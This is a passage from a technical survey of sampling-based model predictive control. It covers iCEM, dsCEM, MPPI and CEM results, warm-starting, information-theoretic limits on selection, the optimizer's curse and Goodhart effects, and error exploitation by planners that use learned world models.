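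The results were more mixed when the planner used a model learned from camera images. On a running task with 366 rollouts per step, iCEM scored 589 and plain CEM scored 419, but plain CEM with 10,000 rollouts scored 685. On a finger-spinning task, iCEM and plain CEM tied at 523 with 366 rollouts. Each score comes from only three training runs. A planning step took iCEM 0.044 seconds, which is fast enough for control intervals of 0.04 to 0.08 seconds, while plain CEM with 10,000 rollouts took 0.18 seconds.

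Walker and colleagues keep the coloured noise but replace the random draws, which form clusters and leave gaps. Their method, dsCEM, computes an evenly spread set of points for a standard Gaussian in advance, then shifts and stretches it to fit the current proposal. Reusing the same pattern in every round limited exploration and could make the search converge too early. To vary the pattern, one version rotates it at random each round, another prepares a different one for each round, and a third does both.

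dsCEM and iCEM were compared on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart. Both methods ran three rounds of 20 to 300 candidates, with 100 runs per setting. Most versions of dsCEM had lower costs, but the advantage shrank as the number of candidates grew. On the cart task, dsCEM's actions were smoother than iCEM's even when iCEM used 10,000 candidates. The version of dsCEM that fitted a full covariance matrix did worse on the cart task than the other versions, even with 40 elites instead of 10. With a 30-step plan, it had to estimate 465 variances and covariances. Neither method was fast enough for real-time use on a single processor core, where a step with 100 candidates took 166 milliseconds and the cart's control interval was 20 milliseconds.

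### Elite selection with noisy scores

If a simulation includes random disturbances, the same plan can have a different cost in each rollout. Suppose a safe plan always has a cost of 10, while a risky one has a cost of 5 with a probability of 15% and 100 otherwise, for an average of 85.75. A planner tries both equally often and keeps the 10% of rollouts with the lowest cost. The risky plan's low-cost rollouts make up 7.5% of the batch, so they fill three-quarters of the elite set. If the next batch contains the plans in that proportion, these rollouts make up 11.25% of it and fill the whole elite set, so only the risky plan is left after two rounds.

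Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, prove a general version of this result for evolutionary algorithms that keep the top fraction of a population. They assume an infinite population, no mutation and continuous score distributions. If $w_i$ is the share of plan $i$ in the population and $G_i(c)$ is its probability of beating the current cutoff $c$, its share after selection is

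$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,G_i(c)}{\rho}$$

A plan's share of the samples grows if it beats the cutoff more than a fraction $\rho$ of the time. As such plans spread, the cutoff gets stricter each round. Eventually only one plan can still beat it that often, and the shares of all the others shrink towards zero. Regardless of average score, the winner is the plan with the best $\rho$-quantile, meaning the score that it reaches or exceeds a fraction $\rho$ of the time.

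A dice game illustrates the result. A player adds up rolls and can stop at any time, but loses everything on rolling a 4. One more roll is worth taking, on average, while the total is below 17, because the five safe rolls add up to 17 and a 4 loses the total. Stopping at 17 or 18 therefore gives the best average. Keeping the top half of the population favours stopping at 11, which has the best median. Keeping the top tenth favours continuing to 42, which leaves the player with nothing in about nine games out of ten. In simulations, keeping the top tenth reliably produced the predicted strategy only with populations above 1,000.

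Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, extend the finding to CEM. They also propose Proportional CE, a variant that optimizes the expected score and can produce better solutions in noisy test problems.

The elite fraction determines how much risk the planner accepts. In the example with two plans, an elite fraction of 20% would favour the safe plan, because the risky one succeeds only 15% of the time. Averaging several rollouts per candidate also reduces the risky plan's advantage. With 16 rollouts each, as in Dierking and colleagues' block-pushing planner, the risky plan would beat the safe one only if all 16 succeeded. The problem does not arise in a deterministic simulation, since every plan then has a single score.

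### Elite averaging and MPPI on a dirt track

Williams and colleagues compared elite selection with MPPI on AutoRally, their one-fifth-scale car. Both planners replanned 40 times a second over a two-second horizon, with the same cost function and noise. The CEM planner averaged the best 20% of candidates, and MPPI used $\lambda = 12.5$.

The CEM version updated only the mean and kept the covariance fixed. In early trials the covariance shrank rapidly once the planner found a good path, which is dangerous for a car whose surroundings change at every step. The team tried several simple ways to widen it again, but none worked well in general. Because the covariance stayed fixed, the experiment compares two ways of averaging candidates and does not test the shrinking search described above.

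The team aimed to drive 100 laps in each direction at three target speeds, using two models learned from 30 minutes of human driving. They completed 17 of the 24 combinations, more than 1,700 laps in all, and abandoned the others because the car drove too recklessly or unstably. The table shows the results with the more accurate model, a neural network.

| Target speed and direction | MPPI: laps completed | MPPI: lap time (s) | CEM: laps completed | CEM: lap time (s) |
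|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 16.98 | 100% | 12.61 |
| 6 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 16.03 | 100% | 12.58 |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 11.78 | 91% | 10.74 |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 12.16 | 85% | 10.83 |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 9.27 | 66% | 8.42 |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | 10.09 | below 50% | – |

With the less accurate model, MPPI completed 89% of laps at 8.5 m/s, and CEM completed fewer than half.

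Williams and colleagues blame CEM's equal weighting of its elites. The cost function has a very large penalty for leaving the track, so MPPI gives almost no weight to a plan that would do so. CEM averages the best 20% of candidates whatever their cost, so if fewer than 20% stay on the track, the average includes some that leave it.

CEM also drove faster at every target speed, which could account for some of its failures. Comparing runs with similar lap times helps separate the two explanations. In the counter-clockwise runs, MPPI with a target of 11 m/s was faster and more reliable than CEM with a target of 8.5 m/s. In the clockwise runs, MPPI was faster but failed more often, because the model wrongly predicted how the car would turn at high speed. The team also repaired the track between the 8.5 and 11 m/s runs, so the surface differed. The team tested only one elite fraction, and a smaller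 one would have excluded more of the plans that left the track.

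## What carrying the plan forward does

CEM can repeat its selection several times before the machine moves. A planner that runs only one round per cycle can still build on earlier rounds if it starts each search from its previous plan. After executing the first action, it drops that action, moves the others forward by one step, fills the empty last slot and samples around the result. This is *plan shifting*, the usual form of warm start in MPC.

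iCEM fills the last slot by repeating the previous final action, while the AutoRally planner inserts a zero. In the earlier trolley example, the plan was (1.5, 0.8, 1.2) and the first move took the trolley to 1.3 metres. Repeating the last action gives a shifted plan of (0.8, 1.2, 1.2), with a cost of 4.35, and inserting a zero gives (0.8, 1.2, 0), with a cost of 4.59. A fresh plan of zeros would have a cost of 21.87.

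Warm starts also help planners that do not sample. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) tested a conventional solver on 60 consecutive MPC problems with 440 variables each. Starting from the previous solution instead of from scratch cut the median number of iterations from 13 to three. Shifting that solution forward before reusing it made the solver only slightly more efficient.

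Some planners also store their predicted states and use them to shape the noise. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) points out that shifting works for the actions but not for these states, which no longer match the state the machine has reached. Its planner therefore recalculates the shape of the noise in every cycle.

### Local search spread over many cycles

An action enters the plan in the last slot and moves one place forward each cycle until the machine executes it. With a horizon of $H$ steps and one update per cycle, an action can go through $H$ rounds of selection. AutoRally replanned 40 times a second over a two-second horizon, so the planner could revise each steering command up to 80 times before the car executed it.

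The rounds select for different things. An action in the last slot can affect only the final predicted state. As it moves forward, more of its consequences fall within the horizon, and the prediction uses more recent measurements.

*Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses this by adding more noise to later actions. The planner can explore more widely there because it still has many chances to correct those actions, while actions close to execution vary less. The method also reduces the noise with each update within a cycle, following an earlier planner called DIAL-MPC.

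### Counting bits over many cycles

If each cycle keeps the best of 1,000 independent candidates, it provides 8.52 bits of KL divergence, so 80 cycles provide at most 682 bits for one executed action. The true figure is usually far lower.

The ceiling can be understood by comparing the planner with one that shifts its plan in the same way but keeps the first candidate it draws, whatever the score, so that its plan drifts at random. Let $P$ describe the planner that selects, $Q$ the one that drifts, and $d$ the KL divergence that selection adds in one cycle. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total is the sum of the contributions of successive choices, each given the ones before it, so 80 cycles of selection have a total divergence of $80d$. The executed action is a result of those choices, so by the data-processing inequality its divergence is at most $80d$.

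Each cycle's selection has to cover the whole plan, however, so one action gets only a share of it. Applying the chain rule to a run of $T$ executed actions gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{u_1 \ldots u_T} \,\|\, Q_{u_1 \ldots u_T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{u_t \mid u_1 \ldots u_{t-1}} \,\|\, Q_{u_t \mid u_1 \ldots u_{t-1}})\right] \le Td$$

The limit is $Td$ because the run has only $T$ cycles of selection, so each executed action adds at most $d$, or 8.52 bits, on average. Each action passes through 80 rounds, but this does not raise the average because every round also applies to 79 other actions.

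Suppose all 80 actions contribute equally to a normally distributed score. Best-of-1,000 then shifts each action by 0.36 standard deviations of the noise per cycle, or 29 over 80 cycles. Over the same cycles, the drifting planner's actions spread to a standard deviation 8.9 times that of the noise. The shift is 3.24 times this larger standard deviation, a divergence of about 7.6 bits.

The divergence also depends on whether it is measured from the previous cycle's proposal or from the first one. Suppose one number in the plan moves by one standard deviation of the noise in each of ten cycles. Each move adds 0.5 nats when measured from the previous cycle's proposal, for a total of 5 nats. If all the moves were in the same direction, the final proposal is 50 nats from the first, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance. If the moves alternated in direction, the plan is back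 where it started, so its divergence from the first proposal is zero.

The ceiling applies only to the comparison with the drifting planner, so the figure of 50 does not break it. The moving baseline measures how much work each search did, including work that only removed noise the planner had just added. A fixed baseline, such as noise around zero control, measures how far the final behaviour is from unoptimized behaviour. A planner that has settled on an excellent plan may barely change it from cycle to cycle, even though a fresh draw would almost never produce that plan.

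The parameter $\alpha$ described earlier determines which baseline MPPI's penalty uses. Williams and colleagues note that the moving baseline, selected by setting $\alpha = 1$, is useful for smooth motion.

### One update per cycle

*Predictive Sampling* argues that it usually makes no sense to run more than one update before measuring the state again, even if each update improves the plan only a little. By the time the first update is finished, the machine has moved and the problem has changed, so measuring the new state is more useful than refining the old plan. The paper calls this "more like surfing than mountain climbing". The planner only has to stay in the best plan's *basin of attraction*, the region from which further improvement leads to that plan. Simple, fast methods can do this even if they converge poorly.

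A simple model supports the argument. Suppose the best plan is a single number that moves by one unit in the time one update takes, and each update closes half the gap to the last measured target. With a new measurement before every update, the plan eventually lags the target by 2 units when it takes effect. With ten updates per measurement, the lag is about 10 units, because the plan almost reaches the measured target but the target has moved ten units since the measurement. In this model, one update per measurement gives the smallest lag whatever fraction of the gap each update closes, provided that measuring takes no time.

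The paper's evidence is a set of demonstrations on a single processor, with updates that took between 1 and 20 milliseconds. A simulated humanoid stood up again after being knocked down, and a robot hand turned a cube to a requested orientation. A four-legged robot often struggled to climb a steep slope when the computer was slow, and slowing the simulation to give the planner more time helped. The demonstrations show that fast replanning can work and that speed matters, but they do not compare one update with several. In Fazlyab and colleagues' driving test, five updates lowered the average cost but doubled the runtime.

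One update per cycle fails when the update is too weak to stabilize the machine. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* treats a warm-started planner as a controller whose memory is its old plan. As noted earlier for linear systems with quadratic costs, an MPPI update changes the old plan less when the planner adds less noise. With very little noise, the machine follows its old plan almost unchanged and hardly responds to new measurements. This weak response leaves the system unstable if small errors grow on their own, as they do with a pole balanced upright, no matter how many samples the planner draws.

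In the simulated test, a cart balanced a pole whose deviations grew by about 8% per step without control. The theory predicted that MPPI would need a noise variance above 0.033. In the full nonlinear simulation, all ten runs failed at variances up to 0.032 and none failed at 0.1 or more. The result was the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 samples.

Adding more noise restores the feedback but leaves fewer useful samples. The proposed remedy, SS-MPPI, calculates the first action or first few actions directly and samples the rest. It kept the pole up at every variance tested. On a simulated four-legged robot, MPPI stood still or fell at variances of 0.1 or less, while SS-MPPI walked at every variance from 0.001 to 3, though its gait was steady only from 0.3 upwards. At a variance of 1, SS-MPPI with 16 samples walked 4.77 metres in 12 seconds, while MPPI with 256 samples covered 3.46 metres. The direct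 calculation needs extra rollouts, which brought SS-MPPI's total to 257 per step.

### Planning as online learning

Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, give a more general account of why reusing the plan works. In *online learning*, a learner repeatedly makes a decision, finds out what it costs and adjusts. Here the decision is the shifted plan $\tilde{U}_t$, and its cost $J_t$ is the one the model predicts from the newly measured state. If $U_t^*$ is the best plan from that state, the planner's total shortfall over a run is its *dynamic regret*:

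$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J_t(\tilde{U}_t) - J_t(U_t^*) \right]$$

The algorithm of Wagener and colleagues has two steps. The first improves the plan using the current cost while penalizing large changes. The second shifts the plan forward to predict the best plan for the next cycle. They draw on a result by Hall and Willett, in which regret grows with the total distance between each new best plan and the shifted version of the previous one. Shifting therefore works well when the world changes as the model predicts, and unpredicted changes add to the regret. Low regret shows only that the plans score well in the model, which may itself be wrong.

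For a Gaussian proposal, the first step has the same form as the earlier gradient-descent version of MPPI, where the step size $\eta$ sets how far the plan moves towards the weighted average of the candidates. Exponential weights and $\eta = 1$ give ordinary MPPI. Equal weights for the elites and zero for the other candidates give CEM's update of the mean, and applying the same rule to the spread gives the rest of CEM.

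Both standard methods fix the step size $\eta$ at 1, but Wagener and colleagues tested other values. In a simulation where the planner had to swing up a pole on a cart using a model with the wrong pole length, step sizes above 1 did significantly better over a wide range of settings when the planner had 1,000 samples. One possible reason is that a single MPPI update falls short of the best plan. In the earlier example with cost $(u-2)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$, an update with a step size of 1 moves the plan from 0 to 1.33, while a step size of 1.5 would move it to 2, where the cost is lowest.

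With few samples, a smaller step size can help because the plan then averages over batches from several control cycles. If each batch gave an independent, equally noisy estimate of the same best plan, a step size of 0.6 would reduce the noise variance to 43% of its value at a step size of 1, as if the planner had 2.3 times as many samples. In a simulation of AutoRally, lap times with 192 samples and a suitable step size were within a couple of seconds of those with 3,840 samples and a step size of 1.

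The results on the real car were less clear. With 64 samples and a target speed of 9 m/s, the step size made no visible difference, perhaps because the steering motor smoothed out the noise. With 1,920 samples, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.6 slowed the average lap from 31.8 to 32.8 seconds. At a target of 11 m/s with 64 samples, the smaller step cut the lap time from 31.1 to 30.3 seconds, but lap times varied by about that much anyway. The driving differed more than the lap times. With a step size of 1, the car often wobbled, turned around once and crashed in one trial, while with 0.6 it drove smoothly.

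### When the old plan stops working

The surfing argument assumes that the plan starts in the right basin and that the basin lasts. *Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic* (2023) notes that warm-starting relies on the situation changing little between steps, and that obstacles tend to create several local minima. A sudden change can leave every candidate close to a plan that no longer works.

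Suppose a vehicle's plan is a single number, the sideways position at which it will pass a certain point. The cost is the squared distance from a preferred position 3 metres to the right, plus 100 for a collision. The planner has settled on 3 metres and generates candidates by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. An obstacle then appears that blocks everything from 2 to 4 metres. A candidate must be at least five standard deviations from the plan to avoid it, so a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.06% chance of containing one. At ten batches a second, the planner would need about three minutes on average to find a way past.

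Repeated selection does not help in the meantime. All the candidates collide and receive the same penalty, so those closest to 3 metres have the lowest cost. Predictive Sampling would keep the old plan unchanged because that plan has the lowest cost in every batch. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 46 candidates in each batch would clear the obstacle, but such wide noise wastes samples in the many cycles when nothing has changed.

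Williams and colleagues guard against this by drawing less than 1% of their candidates around zero control instead of around the current plan. In the example, if zero control takes the vehicle straight ahead, ten such candidates have costs of about 9 each, compared with at least 100 for the others. At $\lambda = 1$ they get almost all the weight, so the plan switches to the safe path within one cycle. This works only if there is a good plan near zero control. It would fail here if the obstacle also blocked the way straight ahead, and zero control is a poor fallback for a robot that falls over without constant correction.

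The team added these samples because a strong disturbance could push all the sampled trajectories into a region from which the car might not recover. They also made the penalty for leaving the track shrink by 10% per step, from 10,000 at the start of the horizon to about 2 at the end. A constant penalty worked in simulation with a perfect model but failed on the real car. After a disturbance, nearly every trajectory would leave the track at some point and get the full penalty. With the shrinking penalty, the planner can still favour the trajectories that stay on the track longest.

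At a target speed of 8.5 m/s, the car once slowed to 1.84 m/s after hitting a bump and still completed the lap. This shows that the complete controller could recover from a disturbance. The team did not test the controller without the reset samples, so it is unknown how much those samples contributed to the recovery.

iCEM carries forward some elite action sequences as well as the mean plan. With the settings Pinneri and colleagues used, it passes three elites to the next time step, each with a random final action. Carrying over all of them would narrow the search too quickly, because old elites tend to beat the new samples and lie close together. The planner also resets its noise to full width at every time step. Reusing elites was especially important when a robot arm had to pick up a box and got no useful reward until the box moved. In that task, reuse preserves a rare success that the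 next batch might miss. It helps less with a new obstacle, since the old elites probably lie near the old plan.

Another remedy is to look for a new starting plan in every cycle. *Adaptive Trajectory Planning and Optimization at Limits of Handling* (2019) does this for a conventional solver that could get stuck on one side of an obstacle. It samples trajectories that the vehicle can follow and uses them to give the solver a feasible starting point. A learned policy can also supply starting plans.

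A planner can also keep several plans and search around each, as *Beyond Pure Sampling* does. This weakens selection only slightly. Splitting 1,000 candidates equally between a route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right leaves 500 for each, which reduces the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ within each group by about one bit. If one route becomes blocked, the planner already has a tested alternative. But drawing new samples can also do harm. Raw samples often violate constraints, and in *Beyond Pure Sampling*, drawing them too frequently kept the optimizer from repairing its plans.

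Some bias towards the old plan is useful, because a vehicle that keeps switching which side of an obstacle to pass on may hit it. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (2025) describes this problem in a neural network trained to imitate an MPC controller. The original controller usually keeps to one option because of its warm start. The network draws a fresh sample at each step, so it can switch between equally good options, which makes the commands jerky. The remedy is to guide the sampling towards a consistent choice.

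## Why stronger selection exploits errors in the model

A planner favours plans that score well, even when the high score comes from an error in the model or the objective. Choosing a plan because of such an error is called *model exploitation*. The argument that stronger selection makes it worse has five steps.

1. A plan's score is its true value plus an error.
2. Selection favours high scores.
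3. Some plans score highly because their errors are favourable, so selection also favours favourable errors.
4. Selecting from more candidates therefore widens the gap between predicted and real results.
5. If the gap grows faster than the score, the real results get worse.

The score here is minus the cost $J$, so higher is better.

The first step is true by definition, since the error $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the score and the true value $v$. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects their ranking. If a simulator underestimates every plan's energy use by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The second step describes what a planner does, although MPPI and CEM may execute an averaged plan that they never scored.

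*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the third step as a result for planners. If each candidate in a fixed set has an error that averages zero, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value. This holds because the winner scores at least as high as the candidate that is truly best. That candidate's score averages its true value, which is at least the winner's true value.

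Selecting plans with high predicted value may not favour overestimated plans if the model's errors depend on true value. For example, if every plan has a positive value and the model predicts half of it, the model underestimates the best plans the most, and the selected plan turns out better than predicted.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives simulated figures for a choice among three options. If the options have equal true values, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The average excess falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are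 two apart. The curse is strongest when the options are nearly equally good, because errors then determine the choice more often.

Suppose that $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and both have a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With $n = 100$, the winner's expected score is $2.51 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a high score is true value, here 1.77. With $n = 1{,}000$, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected true value is 2.29. The winner's expected true value and the amount by which its score is expected to exceed that value both grow from 1.77 to 2.29.

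Drawing more candidates still helps when the error is larger. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true value, the top candidate of a thousand scores 10.25 but has a true value of only 1.03. The fourth step of the argument holds in these examples, but the fifth does not.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *regressional* Goodhart, selection favors noise along with value. This makes predictions too optimistic, but with independent normal errors it never makes stronger selection harmful.

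### A limit on the average error

The inequality behind MPPI also limits how much favourable error selection can pick up. Let $Q$ be the proposal and $P$ the distribution after selection. Replacing $-J/\lambda$ in that inequality with $t\varepsilon$, for any $t > 0$, gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{t\varepsilon}\right]$$

An error that averages zero under $Q$ is *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$ if the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. Normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ meet this condition exactly, and every bounded error meets it for some $\sigma$. Dividing by $t$ gives

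$$\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon] \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$, which gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

Mroueh applied this limit to scores, and here it applies to their errors. Best-of-100 can pick up at most $2.69\sigma$ of error on average, and best-of-1,000 at most $3.44\sigma$. The errors in the normal example, 1.77 and 2.29, are smaller because part of the selection was for true value. When the errors have tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence itself, so strong selection can pick up much more error.

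Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a version of the bound that depends on how much the errors affect the choice. They were studying analysts who try many analyses of the same data and report the most striking one. The bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the errors and the choice. If differences in true value determine the choice, $I$ is close to zero.

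If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, best-of-$n$ has $I = \ln n$, and picking at random from the top fraction $\rho$ has $I = \ln(1/\rho)$. The elites in one round of CEM then have an average error of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}$, which is $2.15\sigma$ for $\rho = 0.1$. For normal errors and large batches, the actual average is $1.755\sigma$.

Repeated rounds can move a plan much further than one round can. In the earlier example, a number moved the same way in ten cycles. Each move shifted the proposal by only 0.5 nats, which limits the error to $\sigma$, but the final proposal was 50 nats from the first, which raises the limit to $10\sigma$. An error that grows in proportion to the number being moved reaches both limits. An error that looks small near the original proposal can therefore become large after many small steps.

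### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound fails if extreme errors are too common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, selection can raise the average error by any amount with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

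Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average error, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% instead adds the same amount with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. At that divergence, selection could raise the average of a normally distributed error by at most 0.07 standard deviations. A planner with a thousand candidates cannot raise the probabilities this much, because best-of-$n$ makes no plan more than $n$ times as likely, but heavy tails still affect what kind of plan it selects.

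The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which grew into that paper, explains why. A normal variable already four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being above five. So if value and error are both normal, a very high score most likely combines a moderate amount of each. With heavy tails, one of them most likely supplies nearly all of the score. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, extreme scores come almost entirely from the error.

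Kwa and colleagues proved the result for a planner that picks at random from all plans scoring above a threshold. If a plan's true value and the error in its score are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the chosen plan's average true value falls back to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

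One reader of the essay disliked the word "catastrophic", because doing no better than without optimization is not very bad. One of its writers replied that how bad this is depends on the starting point. For a walking robot, a plan sampled without selection may be random motor commands that make it fall over.

### When the error depends on the plan

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. A reviewer of the essay objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. This is *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection leads to a region where the usual relation between score and value no longer holds. Learned models are prone to it because they predict well near their training data and worse elsewhere.

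Suppose a driving plan is a single number $u$, the extra speed in a corner, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model predicts a gain of $u$, but the tyres lose grip, so the true value is $u - u^2/4$. The true value is close to the prediction for small $u$, peaks at $u = 2$ and then falls. The table compares this error with the independent normal error above and with a rare simulator fault. The fault affects one plan in a thousand and adds a false bonus, which is so large and variable that the planner always picks the plan with the largest bonus.

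| Candidates $n$ | True value, normal error | True value, rare fault | True value, tyre grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the last two columns, adding candidates first helps and then hurts, even though the winner's score keeps rising. The fifth step of the argument therefore holds only for some errors, and the number of candidates alone does not determine which. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models.

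Making the score more accurate for the best plans does not necessarily help. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. Plans within one standard deviation of average have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have exact scores. The ordinary plans supply nearly all the extreme scores, so stronger selection cannot keep raising the winner's true value. Its limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the ordinary plans most likely to reach an extreme score are those with true values near 1, the top of the noisy range. If every plan had this same noise, the winner's true value would rise without limit.

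### Planners with learned world models

Visual world models allow a direct test, because their planners compare many candidate plans using an imperfect score. Such a model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how each action will change it. The planner receives a picture of the goal and ranks plans by how close their predicted final embedding is to the goal's. With V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner minimizes this distance using CEM, executes the first action and replans. Planners for two related models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, commonly run 30 rounds of 300 candidates, or 9,000 candidates each time they plan.

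To find out why such planners fail, Jia and colleagues took a known solution to each failed task and computed the cost the planner would have given it. If that cost was lower than the cost of every candidate they compared, they could attribute the failure to the search, which hadn't found a plan that scored as well as the solution. Otherwise it was a scoring failure, because at least one candidate had scored at least as well as a real solution.

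On PushT, where a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, all 67 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures.

The Metaworld results show the optimizer's curse. CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed on 68 tasks, and its real cost was always higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The model predicted a typical cost of 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was zero, but only 0.32 for CEM's choices. The fault was in the predictions, because the distance to the goal was a good measure when Jia and colleagues computed it from real outcomes. It then ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 54% when they used predictions.

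They then quadrupled the number of candidates per round.

| Tasks and model | Solved, standard search | Solved, four times as many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks. But the changes in predicted cost had almost no correlation with the changes in real cost (−0.10 and −0.02 for the two models, compared with 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT), so the extra search mostly found plans that only looked better. It did not clearly make real results worse, since the changes from 45 to 43 and from 27 to 34 could both easily be chance.

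A larger CEM run changes where the planner searches as well as how many candidates it considers. To vary only the number of candidates, Jia and colleagues had DINO-WM choose from random subsets of 30 recorded demonstration segments per Metaworld task. A successful segment was available in 95% of tasks, but the model's choice succeeded in only 50%, compared with 45% for a random pick. More candidates raised success from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked segments best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where it ranked them worst. Some decline in the worst group was to be expected, because the tasks were grouped after seeing how well the model ranked their segments. The result illustrates how stronger selection can exploit model errors, but does not show how common this is.

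Jia and colleagues found stronger evidence that model error causes the problem by damaging the model. They stored the PushT predictor's numbers with fewer bits and kept the tasks and planner the same. With DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. A CEM search that started from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits. Averaging the nearest demonstrations, without using the model, solved 53, so searching with the model was much better than averaging at full precision but worse at 5 bits and much worse at 3 bits.

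V-JEPA 2-AC showed the same kind of failure in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. It solved 80 of 90 tasks, but standing still solved 69, so the total is weak evidence that it plans well. All its failures came from scoring plans wrongly. On a separate set of tasks, its cost ranked successful plans above failed ones 97% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but only 38% of the time when computed from the model's predictions, which is worse than chance. On the 23 tasks that required movement, CEM starting from demonstrations solved 12, while averaging the demonstrations solved 21. Averaging had an advantage in this comparison because it used the hand's goal position to find suitable demonstrations, while the planner had only the image.

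### More search with the same score

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found large benefits from raising the number of candidates per plan from 320 to 9,000 while keeping the models and scores the same. When JEPA-WM executed a single plan without replanning, its success rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, from 27.1% to 73.6% on a task with a wall and a door, and from 61.8% to 77.1% on PointMaze, where a ball must reach a goal in a maze. In this range, the benefit of finding better plans outweighed the harm from selecting plans with larger model errors.

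They also executed every candidate from the last round. On PointMaze, after the small search, the top-scored candidate succeeded 56.2% of the time and a random one 34.0%. After the large search, the figures were 75.7% and 76.9%, so the score no longer separated good candidates from bad ones, even though some successful candidates were left unchosen. Even with the small search, the score ranked candidates less accurately in the last round than in the first on PointMaze and Push-T. The optimizer's curse predicts this, because CEM removes the large differences in value first, so errors decide more of the later choices.

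In other experiments, extra search made no difference. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), *Push-T* success was 96% with either 2,400 or 9,000 candidates per plan. The amount of search needed varied widely across combinations of model and task, from 3.3% of the full search to 80%. Once a planner has found an adequate plan, finding one with a slightly better score doesn't improve the outcome, and apparently often doesn't harm it.

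Gradient-based planners can also exploit errors in a model. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compared CEM with two such planners, LatCo and GRASP, which adjust the predicted states along with the actions. One of the models, Fast-LeWM, predicts the end of a plan directly, and CEM used that prediction. LatCo and GRASP needed a chain of one-step predictions, which was less accurate for this model. With LatCo, Fast-LeWM's success dropped sharply on two of the four tasks. The optimizer could make a plan look better under the chained predictions without improving the end state that the model predicted directly. This comparison changes both the optimizer and the prediction it uses, so it does not show that gradients exploit errors more than sampling does.

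### Whether replanning corrects the problem

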